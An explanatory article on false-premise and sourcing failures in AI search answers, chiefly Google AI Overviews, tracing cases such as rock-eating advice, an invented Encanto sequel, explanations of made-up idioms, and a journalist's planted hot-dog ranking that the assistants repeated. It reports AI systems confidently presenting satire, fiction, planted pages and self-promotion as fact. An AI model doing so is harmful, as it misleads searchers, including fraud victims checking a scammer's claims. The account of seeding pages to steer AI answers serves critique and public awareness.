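# False-premise failures in AI search answers, including Google AI Overviews

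## What a false premise is and how an AI search answer is written

A false-premise failure is an error in which an AI-written search answer builds on an untrue assumption in the question instead of correcting it. The best-known examples come from AI Overviews, the summaries that Google shows above its ordinary results for some searches. A language model writes them using web pages found by Google's search engine. Google announced the feature for all users in the United States in May 2024 and reported an audience of more than a billion people in *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025). The same failure can occur in any search-grounded assistant, which is a system that runs a search for the question and has a language model write an answer from the results. ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot work this way when they search the web.

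*Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) pairs unanswerable questions with similar answerable ones to test language models that have search tools. One pair is "How many eggs do tigers lay?" and "How many cubs does a tiger give birth to?" The answer to the second is two to four. A search page can respond to the egg question in four ways. It can give a number, as in "A tiger lays two to four eggs." It can reply that tigers do not lay eggs and usually have two to four cubs. It can decline, with something like "I can't answer that." Or it can omit the AI text and show the ordinary list of links.

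The false premise is the untrue assumption built into the question, here that tigers lay eggs. Answering with a number is premise acceptance, because it treats the assumption as true. The reply about cubs is a premise correction, because it rejects the assumption and adds the nearest true information. Abstention means withholding a direct answer, and researchers use the word broadly. Xie and colleagues count a bare "I don't know", an essential caveat or a statement that the question has no answer as abstention, so a correction scores the same as "I don't know". This is convenient for marking thousands of responses, although only the correction tells the searcher anything about tigers. Their measure excludes the page of links because it contains no model response to mark.

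Xie and colleagues separate false premises from questions whose answer nobody knows yet, such as "Who won the 2030 World Cup in football?", and from questions that leave out something necessary, such as "What is the capital of Georgia?" The first kind can overlap with false premises, since "Who won" assumes that somebody already has. The definition doesn't depend on whether the person asking believes the premise. A child curious about tiger eggs and a journalist trying to trip the system up may type the same question.

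### From the query to the linked answer

In blog posts and guides for website owners, Google outlines how AI Overviews are written. The system starts with the searcher's query and may add its own. The current guide, which Google (2026) announced in May, describes a "query fan-out", in which the model generates several related searches and runs them at the same time. Google gives the example of "how to fix a lawn that's full of weeds", which might lead to searches for "best herbicides for lawns" and "remove weeds without chemicals". Neither search checks whether the lawn has weeds, which is fine for a gardener, but failing to check the premise matters more with the tiger question. An extra search for "how do tigers reproduce" would bring up pages that contradict the premise, while one for "tiger egg clutch size" probably would not. The guide presents fan-out as a way to gather more information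 and does not mention testing the question's assumptions.

Google must also decide whether to show an AI answer, a decision known as triggering. *AI features and your website*, an earlier Google guide, says that AI Overviews appear only when Google's systems find them "additive to classic Search" and that they "often don't trigger". The 2025 explainer adds that they require high confidence in the quality of the response, and describes efforts to keep them off uncommon or nonsensical searches with little good material behind them. A filter that classified the tiger question as nonsensical could stop the process here, and the searcher would see only links, with neither a wrong AI answer nor a correct one.

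The decision to show an AI Overview may happen partly before retrieval and partly after it. A filter can spot some nonsensical queries from their wording alone, but assessing confidence in a response presumably requires some retrieved pages and perhaps a draft. According to Google's *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews*, searchers cannot turn the feature off, but after a search they can select a "Web" filter that shows only text links.

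Google's core ranking systems retrieve pages from the Search index, the store of pages that Google can list in its results. A page must be eligible to appear in ordinary results with a snippet. The conditions for this are largely technical, so the ranking systems have to put reliable pages first. But reliable pages can match a question with a false premise. A search for tiger eggs may return reliable pages on tiger salamanders or tiger moths, which do lay eggs. It may also return a page on how tigers reproduce, which would show that the premise is false if the system compared the page with the question.

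A data void is a topic on which the web has little or no reliable material, so a search returns whatever happens to match. Google used the term in May 2024 to explain why an AI Overview had drawn on satire to answer a question about how many rocks to eat. Questions with false premises are often about such topics, because people rarely publish denials of things that nobody has claimed. Tiger reproduction is a partial exception, because the web has plenty of good material on it and lacks only a page that answers the question as asked.

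A customised version of Gemini, Google's family of language models, writes the answer using the retrieved pages. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025) described the general technique, called grounding or retrieval-augmented generation, in its ruling on remedies in the antitrust case against Google. A system looks up the query in an outside database, such as a search index, and gives the material it finds to the language model, which generates a response. The court cited testimony that generative AI products treat search results as fact, so the quality of the results directly affects the quality of the answer. It also found that Google grounds its Gemini models with a technology called FastSearch, which is faster than full Search because it retrieves fewer documents, but produces lower-quality results. This finding may not apply to AI Overviews, because Google's own accounts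 of the feature refer to its core ranking systems.

The system can correct a false premise in words only when it writes the answer. The model may have two sources for the correction, a retrieved page that contradicts the question and what it learned about tigers in training. Google's 2025 explainer partly describes how the company tries to use both in AI Mode, its more conversational search feature. Google trains that model by rewarding statements that are likely to be accurate and are also supported by the inputs. These requirements are separate, because a page about tiger eggs could support a false statement.

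The overview also needs links to pages that, as Google describes them, support the information in the response. Some of these pages may not have been sources for it because, according to the earlier guide, the models identify more supporting pages while generating the response. *5 new ways to explore the web with generative AI in Search* (Budaraju, 2026) announced changes to how these links appear, and Search Engine Journal's *Google Adds More Links & Link Context To AI Search* reported that more of them would appear near the text they support. Checking each sentence against its linked page could catch a claim about tiger eggs that no page contains, but it would miss the claim if the linked page also made it.

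### Grounded and true

A statement is grounded when the retrieved or cited pages support it, and true when it matches the facts. The four invented statements below show the possible combinations.

| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| **Grounded** | "Tigers usually have two to four cubs." The linked zoo page gives that figure. | "Tigers lay up to six eggs." The linked page, a spoof wildlife guide, gives that figure. |
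| **Ungrounded** | "Tigers give birth to live young." The linked page covers only their stripes. | "Tigers bury their eggs in sand." The linked page covers only their diet. |

Google wrote in May 2024 that it builds AI Overviews to show only information that top web results back up, and that they therefore "generally don't 'hallucinate'" as other language-model products might. This assurance is about grounding, or whether sources support the answer, so a system could meet it in every sentence and still make a false claim, such as that tigers lay six eggs.

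*Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026) reports a test of how often AI Overviews are correct and how often their cited pages support them. Oumi, a startup that sells tools for this kind of testing, used questions from SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions with known answers. Of 1,609 AI Overviews, 39% gave the correct answer and had full support from their cited pages, 52% gave the correct answer but contained at least one claim that the cited pages did not support, and 9% were incorrect. These groups do not match those in the table exactly, because Oumi judged correctness only for the answer to the question but judged support for every claim in the overview.

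Webb also compared two versions of the feature on the same 158 questions, a small sample. After Google moved AI Overviews from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3, the share with a correct answer rose from 89% to 94%, while the share that was both correct and fully supported fell from 52% to 38%. Webb acknowledges that outsiders cannot see what text Google feeds to the model, so some claims that looked unsupported may have had a source that the overview did not cite. In Miami Herald's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, a syndicated New York Times article, a Google spokesperson disputed the study more broadly, objecting that SimpleQA contains errors and does not reflect what people search for.

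The same article describes an overview that rejected a true premise. When asked when the cellist Yo-Yo Ma entered the Classical Music Hall of Fame, Google's system linked to the organisation's website, which lists him, but answered that there was no record of his induction. Any system that corrects premises can make this mistake, so a high correction rate is not necessarily good.

### Earlier systems

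The tiger question does have one direct answer that is literally true, which is "zero". Researchers were already studying whether such an answer is good enough in the 1970s, when people had begun to query databases in ordinary English. In 1978, S. Jerrold Kaplan argued in *Indirect Responses to Loaded Questions* that it is not. He called a question loaded when it indicates that the person asking presumes something false about the subject.

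Kaplan distinguished two ways a question can carry an assumption. A question presupposes something if every direct answer entails it. For example, any day of the week given in reply to "What day does John go to his weekly piano lesson?" entails that John takes lessons. Presumption is wider: a question presumes something if all the direct answers but one entail it. The tiger question presumes that tigers lay eggs, since every number except zero entails it. Someone who already believed that tigers lay no eggs would know the answer and have no reason to ask. A cooperative listener can therefore infer the questioner's belief and should correct it if it is wrong, because leaving it uncorrected implicitly confirms it.

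Kaplan called such a correction a "corrective indirect response" and the alternative "stonewalling". He illustrated stonewalling with an imaginary user who asks a database which students failed the course CIS500 in spring 1977 and gets an empty list. The user then asks whether anyone failed, and the database answers no. When the user asks how many passed, it answers zero. All of these replies are accurate, but the user learns that the course did not take place that term only after asking whether it did.

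His system, CO-OP, avoided this with a fairly simple procedure. It turned each question into a graph, with a node for each set of things mentioned and a link for each relation between them. "Which students got Fs in Linguistics courses?" yields four nodes: students, Fs, Linguistics and courses. If the full query returned nothing, CO-OP ran the connected parts of the graph as smaller queries to check whether any of those also returned nothing. If the database held no linguistics courses, CO-OP replied "I don't know of any linguistics courses" instead of "None." The method needed only the wording of the question and the contents of the database, not general knowledge about universities. Kaplan later published *Cooperative Responses from a Portable Natural Language Query System* (1982) in the journal *Artificial Intelligence*.

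CO-OP's check started from an empty result, which does not transfer easily to the web. A web search for tiger eggs is unlikely to come back empty, because it returns pages that match some of the words, and the presence of results is no sign that the question was wrong. Kaplan's point about expectations transfers better. He thought that a system that converses in ordinary language leads users to assume it follows the ordinary conventions of conversation, including correcting mistakes. A fluent paragraph at the top of a results page seems more likely to create that expectation than a list of links.

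Google had this problem before AI Overviews existed, in its featured snippets, which are passages quoted from one web page and placed above the other results. Hern (2022), in *'Data Void': Google Search To Stop Giving Answers To Silly Questions*, reported that the question "When did Snoopy assassinate Abraham Lincoln?" had once produced the reply "1865". Lincoln did die in 1865, and a web page supported the date, but the reply accepted the false premise that Snoopy, a cartoon dog, killed him. Checking only the date would not have caught this error.

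In the post behind that report, Google announced two changes. The first was a consensus check, which compares the highlighted words of a snippet with other high-quality sources. It would do little for the Snoopy question, since those sources agree on 1865. Second, Google said it had trained its systems to detect false premises better and now showed featured snippets 40% less often in such cases. The company called these searches "not very common" but did not publish their number or how it identified them. If the 40% figure is accurate, about three in five of the snippets that used to appear on such questions still did. For the rest, Google removed the snippet and showed the ordinary results without a correction.

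## The documented cases

Soon after AI Overviews launched in May 2024, screenshots of absurd answers spread on social media. Google first responded that the examples were "generally very uncommon queries" (Fortune, 23 May 2024). Later that month, it wrote that a very large number of the screenshots were fake. It denied that overviews about leaving dogs in cars, smoking while pregnant or depression had ever appeared, but admitted that several other strange answers were real.

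Cases like these are hard to check afterwards, because the text of an overview can change from one search to the next and the person who saw it usually has only a screenshot. Google's denial doesn't settle whether a case is real, since the company had a reason to play the problem down. A case is much stronger if a second person got a similar answer or if Google admitted it, since the company gained nothing by admitting to advice about eating rocks. Genuine answers that disappeared before anyone else tried the search can fail both tests, so the confirmed cases are probably only some of the real ones.

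Some of the false answers repeated satire or a joke, some presented fiction as fact, some had no source for their main claim, and some repeated pages or posts that people had written to deceive. Only some of the searches contained a false premise. A search for how many rocks to eat wrongly assumes that people should eat them, unlike a search for how to stop cheese sliding off a pizza, though both returned bad advice.

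### Satire and jokes

The query "how many rocks should I eat each day" produced an overview that cited "UC Berkeley geologists" as recommending at least one small rock a day. *Google's AI-Generated Search Results Keep Citing The Onion* (Molloy, 2024) traced the advice to a 2021 article in The Onion, a satirical website.

The overview linked to a copy of the joke on the website of ResFrac, a geological software company. ResFrac's *Geologists Recommend Eating At Least One Small Rock Per Day* (2021) reproduces part of the Onion article, which the company posted because the geophysicist in The Onion's photograph was one of its advisers. The extract suggests hiding loose rocks in peanut butter or ice cream. It ends with geologists issuing a warning after several people went to hospital for trying to eat boulders, followed by a link to the full article. A human reader would recognise the joke from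 the boulders alone, but a system that assessed the page mainly by the site it was on might not, because a geological software company would normally be a credible source on rocks. This is a guess, as Google has explained only that few other pages addressed the question.

The overview accepted the premise by giving a number other than zero. Grounding the answer in a web page did not prevent the error, because the linked page did contain the advice. Google said that the overview "faithfully linked" to one of the only websites that covered the subject, and that practically nobody had searched for the question before the screenshots spread. In May 2024, ResFrac added a note to the page welcoming its "AI visitors".

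Google admitted in the same post that advice to put glue on pizza came from a discussion forum. Thomas Germain, a BBC technology journalist, recalled the case in *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, a Scientific American podcast interview with Pierre-Louis. As he remembered it, someone had asked about cheese that always slid off a homemade pizza, and the AI suggested mixing glue into the cheese. The question contained no false premise, so checking its assumptions would not have helped. The overview failed because it treated a forum joke as cooking advice. Google announced its first fixes in May, but on 12 June Roytburg (2024), in *The 'Google bombing' 2000s trend is back*, still listed glue on pizza as a "persistent recommendation".

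AI Overviews can repeat jokes that few people have read. Futurism reported that an overview credited the musician MJ Lenderman with 14 Grammy awards when he had won none. Its source was a single, little-noticed tweet congratulating him on "his record 14 Grammy wins tonight". The author Chuck Wendig, who has no cat, wrote in a December blog post that an overview for the search "Does Chuck Wendig have a cat" said he had one called Boomba. Within weeks, according to PC Gamer, an overview was citing a blog in which Wendig joked about a cat called Sir Mewlington Von Pissbreath. The question about Wendig has no false premise, and "no" would have been a correct answer.

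A publisher can label a story as a joke, but copies on other sites may not carry the label. On April Fools' Day in 2020, Ben Black, who runs a community news site in the Welsh town of Cwmbran, published a story saying the town had set a new Guinness World Record for the most roundabouts per square kilometre. He made up the figure and a quote from a resident. He marked the story as a prank that afternoon, but by the next day a larger news site had picked it up, and he could not get that version removed. The BBC's *Google AI presented my April Fools' story as real news* (2025) reports that when he searched for his old stories on 1 April 2025, an AI overview said Cwmbran reportedly had the world's highest concentration of roundabouts. A driving website listed below the overview carried the same story.

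The evidence for the Cwmbran case is weaker than for the rocks case because it rests on a screenshot that Black supplied. Google told the BBC that it was looking into the matter, but did not confirm or deny it. The article does not give Black's exact search, so it is unclear whether his wording assumed that the record was real. The word "reportedly" expressed a little doubt about the claim but did not indicate that the story was a joke.

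Microsoft's search chatbot, Bing Chat, had a similar failure in March 2023, more than a year before AI Overviews launched. A commenter on Hacker News, a technology forum, had joked that Google would shut down Bard, the chatbot it had just released. When Twitter user Juan Buis asked Bard how long that would take, Bard replied that it had already happened. Windows Central's *Google Bard says it's 'already shut down' in obvious mistake* (2023) reported the error. Tom Warren, an editor at The Verge, then asked Bing Chat about Bard. It replied that Google had shut Bard down, and it cited the Windows Central article as its source. The Verge's *Google and Microsoft's chatbots are already citing one another* (2023) adds that someone had used ChatGPT to write fake news coverage of the shutdown.

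Bing cited an accurate page whose headline called the claim an obvious mistake, but it repeated the claim and left out the correction. Sean Endicott, who wrote the cited article, reported in Windows Central's *Google Bard and Bing Chat made it look like I shared fake* (2023) that after about a day Bing declined to comment on the subject, and that it later answered correctly with a link to the same article. Finding a better page would not have fixed the first answer, because the page Bing had already contained the necessary information.

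An AI assistant has also cited satire as a source for serious news. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, built on earlier BBC research. For the study, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries assessed answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity to questions about current affairs. Press Gazette describes one answer in which Gemini, asked whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, named a satirical segment on Radio France as its source but linked to a YouTube video from The Telegraph. Anyone who followed the link to check the source would not have found the satire. The question assumed nothing false, and an answer can be right even if it cites satire, so this is a sourcing failure.

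### Fiction taken as fact

In December 2024 the journalist Jason Schreier wrote on Bluesky that he had been excited to tell his children about a sequel to the Disney film *Encanto*, until he scrolled down and learned that Google's AI had made it up. Willison repeated the search, "encanto 2", and got the same result (*Google search hallucinates Encanto 2*, 2024). The overview gave the title as *Encanto 2: A New Generation* and the US release date as 25 August 2024. It described a plot about an older Mirabel, the heroine of the first film, and her grandson José.

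These details came from Idea Wiki, a site where fans write entries for films and series that do not exist. Its page on the sequel had an information box like those on pages about real films, and the overview took the release date from that box. The overview also linked to an article about fan art on Instagram and a very short article based on a remark by the original film's director.

The overview contained two signs of an error. It described the film as "scheduled for release" on a date that had passed four months earlier. Further down, it reported that a director had hinted a sequel might be in the works, which makes little sense if the film already has a plot and a release date. Readers had to click "Show more" to see this part, and Willison worked out what had happened only after doing so.

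The search "Encanto 2" is not a question, so its premise depends on who types it. A parent may believe that the film exists or may want to find out whether it does. In both cases, a useful answer would say that there was no such film and perhaps include the director's remark about a possible sequel. Willison noted that people often search for sequels that don't exist and thought that Google could recognise such searches and take extra care with them.

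The SCP Foundation is a much larger body of fiction whose writers describe monsters and haunted objects in numbered scientific records. In June 2026, Harrison Dupré reported in *Google's AI Overviews Feature Is Telling Users That SCP Horror Fiction Entities* that a search for "SCP-565" returned an overview about a dead man's head that moves across the seabed like a crab. According to the overview, DNA and dental records had identified the man, and readers could consult an "official" document for more. The overview did not indicate that the head was fictional.

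Harrison Dupré found at least 20 overviews that presented SCP entries as fact. Some mentioned "lore" or the SCP "universe", but very few called the entries fictional. The overview for SCP-426, a fictional toaster that makes anyone who mentions it speak of it in the first person, began, "Hello, I am SCP-426".

The Next Web's *Google's AI is confidently telling people that horror fan-fiction monsters are real* (2026) points out that the SCP project's own website makes it plain that the entries are invented. The overviews left this out and gave only the contents of the stories. Harrison Dupré accepts that most people who search for an SCP entry are probably fans who know that it is fiction. But a child who has come across one on social media may be searching to find out whether it is real, and the overview would give that child the wrong answer.

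### Invented idioms

The overviews about rocks and *Encanto 2* drew on web pages, but in April 2025 people discovered that AI Overviews would also explain sayings they had just made up. Tangermann, in *You Can't Lick a Badger Twice*, credits the discovery to the author Meaghan Wilson-Anastasios, who posted about it on Threads. She had asked for the meaning of "peanut butter platform heels". According to the overview, the phrase alluded to an experiment that used peanut butter to show how high pressure can create diamonds.

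The example that spread furthest was "You can't lick a badger twice", which Greg Jenner posted on Bluesky. According to the overview, it meant you cannot trick someone a second time. Engadget's *You can trick Google's AI Overviews into explaining made-up idioms* reports similar results for several phrases its staff invented. The overviews explained "You can't marry pizza" as a playful remark about marriage as a commitment between two people. They explained "You can't golf without a fish" as a riddle about needing the right equipment, suggesting that a golf ball might count as a fish because of its shape.

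People got these answers by typing a phrase followed by the word "meaning". This is a normal way to look up a real idiom, and it works well. When the phrase is new, the extra word supplies the false premise that it is an established saying with a meaning. An answer could correct the premise by stating that no such saying appears to exist, and perhaps offering a guess at what the words might suggest. None of the reports compares the same phrase with and without the extra word, so they don't show how much difference it made. But the answers called the phrases idioms, sayings and expressions, which fits this explanation.

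The interpretations were often reasonable. "Lick" can mean "defeat", so a warning about tricking a badger twice is a plausible reading of the words. The false part was the claim that people used the phrase this way. The difference is clearer in Tangermann's example, "never wash a rabbit in a cabbage". The overview explained, sensibly, that rabbits are naturally clean and that bathing can stress them, but it presented this as the meaning of a saying that nobody uses.

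The same phrase could also get different meanings on different attempts. Tangermann quotes two overviews for "the bicycle eats first". In one it was a humorous idiom about cyclists eating enough, particularly carbohydrates, and in the other it was a metaphor for learning to balance before trying harder skills. Two explanations of an established idiom would normally agree on its meaning, even if their wording differed. The disagreement suggests that the system was generating an interpretation from the words each time.

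Sometimes no explanation appeared. In *You can't lick a badger twice*, Doug Belshaw wrote that he had tried to reproduce the effect and failed. In later tests for PC Gamer's *AI Overview is still 'yes, and'-ing completely made up idioms*, some invented phrases got an explanation, while one about a "woman's job" got no AI answer. A single search is therefore not enough to show that Google has fixed the problem, or that everyone who typed a phrase saw the same bad answer.

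Some overviews added details that made the sayings look more genuine. The diamond experiment gave Wilson-Anastasios's phrase an origin. Slashdot's *Google AI Fabricates Explanations For Nonexistent Idioms*, a summary of a Wired report, describes fabricated etymologies as a common feature of these answers. Its example, "a loose dog won't surf", received a detailed and plausible explanation. According to the summary, the overviews sometimes included reference links, which made the sayings seem more legitimate.

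Willison (2025) searched on 23 April for the meaning of "A swan won't prevent a hurricane", a phrase he had just made up. In the overview, the swan stood for something small and harmless and the hurricane for something too powerful to stop. Links beside it led to a LinkedIn article about Hurricane Milton as a possible "black swan event" (a rare and unexpected event) and to a 2014 article called "Coping with Black Swans". Willison called the links completely unrelated to the saying, and neither title suggests that the article contains it. The links do share words with the saying, as would be expected from a search in a data void.

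Google's results page could also contain evidence against the overview. Android Authority's *Hilarious gibberish or AI's fatal flaw* (2025) reproduced the effect with its own phrases and found that the page with the explanation also reported no results for the exact wording. Kaplan's CO-OP treated an empty result as a reason to check the assumptions in a question. Google had something close to an empty result and still showed an explanation. The lack of an exact match is a good reason not to present the meaning as settled, though it doesn't prove that the saying doesn't exist, since the searcher may have misremembered the wording.

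Google did not dispute these answers. In a statement to Android Authority, it described the queries as "nonsensical or 'false premise' searches" for which the web held little content. Android Authority's *Here's what's going on with Google's funny explanations of made-up expressions* (2025) includes the statement and another example, "an empty cat is worth a dog's ransom". The idioms are the most widely reproduced of these failures, because so many people got similar answers from phrases of their own.

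### Pages and posts written to deceive

In February 2026 Germain deliberately tried to mislead a search engine, to test how easy it was. The Onion and the SCP writers had meant only to amuse or frighten people. Germain published an article on his personal website that ranked technology journalists by their ability to eat hot dogs. He put himself first, citing a contest in South Dakota that never took place. The list also included real reporters, who had agreed to take part, and some invented ones. According to Newser's *I Fooled AI Into Thinking I'm a Hot Dog Eating Champ* (2026), the article took him 20 minutes to write.

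Within a day, the Gemini app, AI Overviews and ChatGPT were repeating his ranking to people who asked about the subject, but Anthropic's Claude was not. Gizmodo's *You Can 'Hack' ChatGPT to Become the World's Best Anything* suggests that Claude was either more discerning or slower to pick up the page. Germain's test doesn't show which explanation is right, so it's unclear whether Claude rejected the page or never retrieved it.

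The question "Which tech journalists can eat the most hot dogs?" presupposes that someone has found out. When Gizmodo tried it after the story became known, Google's overview no longer named Germain. It corrected the premise with the text "there are no prominent tech journalists known for competitive hot dog eating". Further questions produced an overview about a "misinformation case" involving an unnamed journalist, with no link to Germain's page or his BBC article.

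ChatGPT first gave Gizmodo a list of hypothetical champions, with the journalist Kara Swisher at the top, because it had no real data. Asked for real information, it mentioned Germain's title, called it fake and linked to his page. By then other people had written about the hoax, so both systems had much better sources than on the first day. The improved answers show how the systems performed once the web contained a correction, but most false pages never receive one.

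Germain had also written an article about traffic police who were good at hula-hooping, with made-up officers and police departments. When Pierre-Louis searched Google for "best traffic cops at Hula-Hooping" while interviewing him, the overview still drew on his website and listed several of these officers, including a Portland sergeant who supposedly used hoops to direct traffic. This is useful confirmation because someone other than the page's author ran the search.

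A similar attempt by Katie Notopoulos, a reporter at Business Insider, failed. She published an article that put her first in a later hot-dog contest, but the assistant still named Germain as champion. Germain could not remember whether the assistant was Google's or ChatGPT. He thought her attempt failed mainly because his claim appeared in more places, including his own BBC article, which repeated the claim to explain that it was false. If he is right, reports that debunk a claim can make it more prominent, much as Bing used the Windows Central article as evidence that Bard had shut down. But this is Germain's guess about one attempt, and he acknowledged that there could be other reasons.

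Germain chose a silly subject to draw attention to a commercial practice. Gizmodo relays several of his examples, including a brand of cannabis gummies that AI answers falsely described as "free from side effects". Answers about hair transplant clinics in Turkey and companies selling gold investments drew on press releases from the businesses they recommended. The problem is that such answers treat an advertisement as an independent assessment, even when the question, such as which clinic is best, contains no false premise.

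People were manipulating Google's results long before it had AI answers. Roytburg recalls that in 2005 a prank made George W. Bush's official biography the top result for "miserable failure". Anyone who clicked on it could see that the page was an ordinary biography. Germain made a similar point to Pierre-Louis about his own website, where he calls himself the world's best hot-dog eater. A reader who lands on that page will probably suspect bias, but an AI answer can repeat the claim without that context.

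A criminal case reported in September 2026 involved much greater harm. *Man Used Poisoned Google AI Overviews to Trick Women* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) describes FBI allegations that an Oregon man and an accomplice took about $1.3 million from at least 26 women in four states. The man allegedly met women through dating apps, sometimes posing as a San Francisco 49ers football player. The accomplice allegedly posed as his financial adviser, and together they allegedly persuaded the women to put money into fake investments. The article does not report a conviction.

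The man had posted widely on Instagram, TikTok and LinkedIn as an injured receiver for the team. According to court documents, some of the women became suspicious and looked him up online, but because of his posts, search engines and AI "occasionally stated" that he was a real 49ers player. In an Instagram post that no longer exists, he shared screenshots of an AI Overview that called him a wide receiver for the 49ers, apparently as proof.

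A screenshot from a man accused of fraud would normally be poor evidence of what Google displayed. The court documents make this one more credible because they describe the victims' own searches, although the passage Harrison Dupré quotes does not name AI Overviews. According to that passage, the man's social media posts led to the false answers. It does not say that he set out to manipulate Google, as the headline's word "poisoned" may suggest, and he may have meant the posts only for the women.

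The women who looked him up were right to be careful. If they asked whether he played for the 49ers, their question contained no false premise, so a system that only checked for false premises would have found nothing to correct. It would have needed to detect that the evidence for his career came from him, or to check the team's roster.

### The main cases by date

The dates are those of the answers or, for the EBU and fraud cases, of the reports.

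| Date | Query | Answer | Where the false content came from | Documented by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Whether Google had shut down Bard | Bing Chat: yes | A forum joke, by way of an article calling the claim a mistake | Windows Central; The Verge |
| May 2024 | "How many rocks should I eat?" | At least one small rock a day | An Onion article, copied on a software company's site | Molloy; Google admitted it |
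| May 2024 | How to stop cheese sliding off pizza (as Germain recalled it) | Use glue | A forum joke | Google admitted it |
| December 2024 | "encanto 2" | A sequel with a plot and release date | A fan-fiction wiki | Schreier; Willison reproduced it |
| April 2025 | Exact search not reported | Cwmbran reportedly has the highest concentration of roundabouts | An April Fools' story from 2020 | BBC, from Black's screenshot |
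| April 2025 | "You can't lick a badger twice", with "meaning" | You cannot trick someone twice | No source for the saying | Jenner; Engadget and Android Authority got similar results |
| April 2025 | "a loose dog won't surf", with "meaning" | A detailed explanation of the supposed saying | No source for the saying | Wired, as summarised by Slashdot |
| April 2025 | "A swan won't prevent a hurricane", with "meaning" | Some forces are too powerful to stop | No source for the saying; links about "black swans" | Willison |
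| October 2025 | Whether Elon Musk gave a Nazi salute | Gemini cited satire as its source | A Radio France segment | EBU; Press Gazette |
| February 2026 | Which tech journalists are best at eating hot dogs | Germain, in Gemini, AI Overviews and ChatGPT | A page Germain wrote as a test | Germain; Gizmodo |
| 2026 | "best traffic cops at Hula-Hooping" | Officers who do not exist | A page Germain wrote as a test | Pierre-Louis reproduced it |
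| June 2026 | "SCP-565" | A real head that walks on the seabed | Horror fiction | Harrison Dupré |
| September 2026 | Searches about a man posing as a 49ers player | He plays for the team | His own social media posts | Court documents, quoted by Harrison Dupré |

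## Three accounts of what goes wrong

Much of the disagreement about these cases is over which step failed. Google mostly blames the searches and the web pages that happen to match them. Its critics blame the design, saying Google built a system that answers questions without checking whether they make sense. The more sympathetic interpretive defence is that a good listener tries to find sense in an odd phrase, and that the only error is presenting the result as an established meaning.

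### Google's account

Liz Reid, Google's head of Search, explained the company's position in the May 2024 post. Google says AI Overviews are meant to state only what top results support, which would give them less room to invent things than a chatbot that writes from its training data alone. Reid therefore expected errors to occur when the system misreads the query, misses a nuance of language on the web, or has little good information to draw on.

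The rocks and glue answers give this account some support, since in both the false advice was already on the web.

A Google executive used the same reasoning to defend Gemini in 2025, after a Super Bowl advertising campaign showed it helping a Wisconsin cheesemonger with a product description. The description gave Gouda's share of the world's cheese consumption as 50 to 60%. According to Straight Arrow News' *Users catch Google AI Overviews inventing fake facts*, the travel blogger Nate Hake called this "unequivocally false". The executive replied that it was not technically a hallucination, because Gemini is "grounded in the web" and several sites repeat the figure. By this definition, an error does not count as a hallucination if it appeared on a website first. That distinction may help an engineer decide what to repair, but it makes no difference to a reader who wants an accurate answer.

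Google applied the same account to the invented idioms in its April 2025 statement to Android Authority. It said that when people enter nonsensical or false-premise searches, its systems look for the most relevant results in the limited material available. Google said this was "true of Search overall", and that it sometimes also showed an AI Overview to provide "helpful context". Search engines have always returned near matches, and these are often useful, since someone who gets a film title slightly wrong usually still wants the film. But a paragraph defining an invented phrase hides the fact that none of the near matches contains it, which the searcher could see from a list of results.

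Both the post and the statement say that AI Overviews and featured snippets are similarly accurate, but neither gives a figure. The comparison offers little reassurance about false premises, since a featured snippet gave a date for Snoopy's assassination of Lincoln, which never happened.

Google's other main argument is that the embarrassing searches are unusual. Reid wrote that the company had tested AI Overviews before launch with samples of typical queries, a proportion of real search traffic and testers who tried to provoke failures, but that millions of users then entered many new searches, including nonsensical ones "seemingly aimed at producing erroneous results". Popular Science's *Study* quotes a similar reply from another Google spokesperson, Ned Adriance, in 2026: "Most of these examples are unrealistic searches that people wouldn't actually do." His reply follows a passage about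 people gaming the system, so he may have meant deliberate manipulation rather than errors in general.

Sarkar (2025), writing from outside Google, makes the most radical version of this argument in *Gluing Pizza, Eating Rocks, and Counting Rs in Strawberry*. He argues that people who searched for the rock question after it became famous already knew not to eat rocks. They wanted an absurd answer to laugh at and share, so the wrong answer was, in a sense, the correct one. He estimates that the number of these searchers who needed the advice was "probably zero". If he is right, the spread of a screenshot is poor evidence of how many people an answer misled, though it is still evidence of how the system handles a false premise. Sarkar limits his claim to blatant absurdities and accepts that subtler errors could mislead people who don't know enough to spot them.

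Pixel Envy's *Google Comments on Its Sloppy Summaries* identifies a further difficulty with the argument from rarity. Google promotes its AI answers as a way to handle long, unusual requests, such as a seven-day meal plan for a student in a dorm who is on a budget and has only a microwave. Hardly anyone types that exact request either. Pixel Envy found that even a shortened version was too rare for Google Trends, which measures the popularity of searches, to have any data on it. The ordinary results did not fully answer the request, so the system had to combine material from several pages. Google therefore cannot promote the feature for handling unusual searches and also excuse its advice to eat rocks on the grounds that the search was unusual. Google could reply that the web has many good pages about microwave meals and almost none about eating rocks, but then the problem is the lack of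 good pages, not the rarity of the search.

Not all complaints concern strange searches. When critics objected to AI Overviews on health, Google replied that its clinicians had reviewed the examples and found that "in many instances, the information was not inaccurate", according to Tom's Guide's *'We work to make broad improvements'*. Google added that high-quality websites supported the information. This defence is stronger than saying only that the answers matched their sources, because it also addresses whether the information was true. However, "many instances" is not all of them, so the critics may have been right about the others.

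Other critics dispute the claim that AI Overviews stay accurate because top search results support them. Benj Edwards of Ars Technica, quoted by Pixel Envy, called this a false assumption about ranking. He argued that pages can rank highly because their owners have learned to optimize for the algorithm, so an answer built from those pages can have the same faults.

Edwards accepts that the overviews follow their sources, but the idioms suggest that they sometimes don't. Straight Arrow News searched for "milk the thunder meaning" and got an overview citing an article that explained "steal someone's thunder" and "crying over spilt milk" but did not contain "milk the thunder". A later search for the same words returned entirely different sources. No page could have supported the statement that Willison's newly invented line about a swan and a hurricane was a saying with a known meaning. Google's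 account is weakest here, because a data void explains only why Google found no good page about the phrase. It does not explain why the system defined the phrase anyway, when Google says that it shows only what top results support.

Oumi's comparison of Gemini 2 and Gemini 3, which Google disputes, suggests that the gap between answers and sources extends beyond idioms. If the results are sound, Gemini 3 was right more often than Gemini 2, but its cited pages supported less of what it wrote. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the answers are accurate because top results support them.

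### The critics' account

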